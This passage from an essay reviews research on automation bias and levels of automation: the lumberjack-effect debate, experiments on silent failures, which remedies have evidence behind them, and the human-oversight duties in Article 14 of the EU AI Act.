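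Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study tested crews on a plant fault rather than a failure of the automation. A valve did not close, but the procedure system apparently kept working. An aid that helps crews deal with plant faults may well help more when it automates more. A similar test would be to give the Royal Majesty's officers an engine fault while the GPS had a good satellite fix.

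They also question the measure of awareness, which asked operators which readings were important but not what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, it could also have missed a real effect on failures. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

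The objection about what failed is the most damaging because it explains the result without appealing to chance. The objection about numbers is fair, but it also applies to much of the laboratory work, and Onnasch and her colleagues cited the limited power of single studies as a reason to combine them. The operators' reports are useful, but the cases give several reasons not to treat what people say about automation as a measure of how they use it.

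In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, citing three aviation events. Automation can work as designed on bad data from another source, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot did. This is a good argument for a wider definition, but it works as a defence of the nuclear experiment only if the stuck valve also gave the procedure system bad data.

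In another experiment on nuclear emergency procedures, Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions and found that the most automated one lowered workload and supported good performance but reduced situation awareness. The two experiments used similar equipment but produced conflicting results on awareness, perhaps partly because researchers measure it in such different ways. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect carries over to real work.

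### Levels as a guide for designers

Even if the trade-off is real, designers may not be able to use the levels to manage it. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies. Several airlines dropped the levels after trying them in service, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

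The levels of driving automation that SAE International uses for cars have been criticised for leaving out automatic emergency braking. That omission matters in the Tempe crash because Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

David Kaber, whose paper Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, agrees that the experiments conflict and that the models often fail to describe operators in complex systems. He would still keep the levels of automation, because they are handy and designers have nothing better, but divide them more finely so that they predict more. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that after 65 years of imprecise predictions, the fault probably lies in the concept. They add that the levels don't address some questions designers face, such as whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest. Anyone supervising several coding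 agents has the same question.

Kaber's argument for keeping an imperfect tool is reasonable if designers use the tool to list their options, but much weaker if they use it to predict performance. The most popular recommendation, to choose a middle level of automation, shows why. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes earlier work in which Kaber and Mica Endsley divided automation into ten levels and found the best performance at low to intermediate ones. But Onnasch and her colleagues doubted that any middle level is best in general, since each increase in automation seemed to bring both an advantage and a disadvantage.

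Studies of AI that explains its output are similarly inconsistent. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), experiments with systems at the same level of automation, where the AI suggests one option, have produced conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias. The level alone evidently isn't enough to predict whether people will follow wrong advice.

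### Newer tests of the trade-off

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, ran a much larger experiment than most of those in the meta-analysis. They gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task with one of two aids. The lower-degree aid highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. The higher-degree aid found the conflicts and resolved them by moving one aircraft to a higher altitude. Both aids handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and did nothing about the same six.

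Students with the greater aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, a difference of about half a standard deviation, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. This supports the lumberjack effect for speed. It doesn't show that the danger lies in automating action selection, because the aids also differed in analysis and implementation. The students with the lesser aid also had to judge flight paths throughout the session, so they were already doing most of the work that a missed conflict required.

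*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) separates the later stages of automation better. Participants in a simulated submarine tracked vessels unaided, with automation that recommended actions, or with automation that carried them out. Late in the task, the automation began misclassifying vessels. People whose automation acted for them were less likely to notice the errors than people who received recommendations, and just after the failure they classified vessels less accurately than the unaided group. But they did no worse than the unaided group when they later did the task by hand.

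That result suggests a distinction between open breakdowns and silent failures. After an open breakdown, people know they have to take over but may no longer have the skill to do it. In a silent failure, the automation keeps running but gets things wrong, so people first have to notice the error. The delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured includes the time people took to notice, so it may reflect poor monitoring more than lost skill. Most of the failures in the eight cases were also silent.

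An experiment on aiming weapons also supports leaving the last step to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon's release than when the computer did everything.

### Where the four stages fit badly

The engine monitor, the car and the coding agent have the same entry for stage in the first table, but they failed in very different ways. The monitor missed a fault, the car detected a person but predicted the wrong path for them, and the agent wrote code that ignored part of what the customer needed. For a machine that spans all the stages, the stage entry is less useful than knowing where the error arose and where a person could first have seen it.

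An error can arise several stages before the point where the operator sees its effects. The Royal Majesty's error arose in acquisition, but the officers mostly saw its results on a tidy map and in a steady course. Suppose each of four stages is right 95 percent of the time when the stages before it are right, and no stage corrects an earlier error. The final result is then right about 81 percent of the time. Only 23 percent of the wrong results begin in the last stage, so someone who checks only that the machine carried out its plan correctly will miss more than three-quarters of them. Machines sometimes catch their own earlier errors, as a coding agent does when a test fails, but a test based on the same misunderstanding won't reveal the error.

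The distinction between neighbouring stages can also matter little to the person using the aid. In icing, for example, the diagnosis nearly determines which recovery to make. Two stages can also be equally reliable without being comparable, as with the location cues and firing advice.

Ranking whole systems is even harder. One program might hide the mammograms it considers healthy and leave the doctor to judge the rest unaided. Another might show every image and recommend whether to recall the woman. The first program has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage, and nobody has a common unit for comparing levels with stages. Onnasch and her colleagues acknowledge this problem, and none of their 18 experiments included such a comparison. A hospital choosing between the two programs would learn more by asking which errors a doctor could still discover with each.

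The cases suggest that the effort of checking the automation and the time available for it matter at least as much as the stage of automation. Operators can also learn from a failure only if they find out about it. A system's stage and level of automation don't indicate any of these conditions.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table orders the main remedies roughly by how strongly their evidence supports them.

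| Remedy | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show when the aid is likely to be wrong | Volunteers with engine gauges, instructor pilots in icing | More failures detected, fewer stalls |
| Let people discover a failure early on | Students on the space-station simulator | 2 of 44 followed a later wrong diagnosis, against 9 of 44 |
| Return the task for ten minutes | Volunteers with engine gauges | Better detection afterwards |
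| Search before seeing the prompts | People searching for cancers | Fewer cancers missed overall, but more when the prompts were right |
| Explain omission and commission errors | Students in a flight task | Wrong directives followed fell from 64 to 43 percent, with no change in omissions |
| Add a second person | Students in a flight task | No improvement |
| Order people to check, or display "Verify" each time | Students in a flight task | No significant improvement |

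Showing people when to doubt the aid ranks first because two research groups found that it helped in quite different tasks, one of them with professional pilots. However, it works only if the aid is less confident when it is wrong, which designers can't always ensure. Letting people experience failures early ranks next because it greatly reduced errors, though the result was only just significant and the benefit has been observed for only about two hours. Returning the task to the operator worked in the 1996 experiment, but it is hard to know how often a working crew would need this. Having people search before they see the aid's answer ranks lower because it could do harm when the aid is excellent.

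The two remedies at the top of the table either indicated which outputs to check or let people experience a failure directly, while the orders and prompts at the bottom did not indicate when to check. This pattern comes from comparing separate experiments, so it is only a hypothesis. An experimenter could test it by giving the same people a constant prompt and a selective one.

Adding a second automated check may help more than training the human supervisor better. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers refused, though blocking a recognisably dangerous command is easier than finding a subtle defect. The second check also has to be independent of the automation it monitors, unlike the position alarm on the Royal Majesty.

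### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union has written one of these remedies into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing, in a form that people can oversee. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations to a person making a decision.

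These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Skitka's experiment is the closest test of the awareness requirement. Ordering students to verify did little, but explaining the errors made them less likely to follow wrong directives, so awareness can help with the recommendations that the article singles out. The explanation did not help with events that the aid failed to announce. A hospital that meets the requirement with a paragraph in a manual should expect little protection against cancers its AI leaves unmarked.

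Article 14's other requirements could do more, depending on how companies meet them. For example, a system that shows its confidence in each case would help people understand its limits and show them when to check. But the article does not say how much checking is enough. Without that standard, an inspector can't tell whether an overseer is complacent in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, but they worked side by side and one student in each pair had other duties, so separate checks may work better. The checks still won't be fully independent, because both people will know that the system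 has declared a match.
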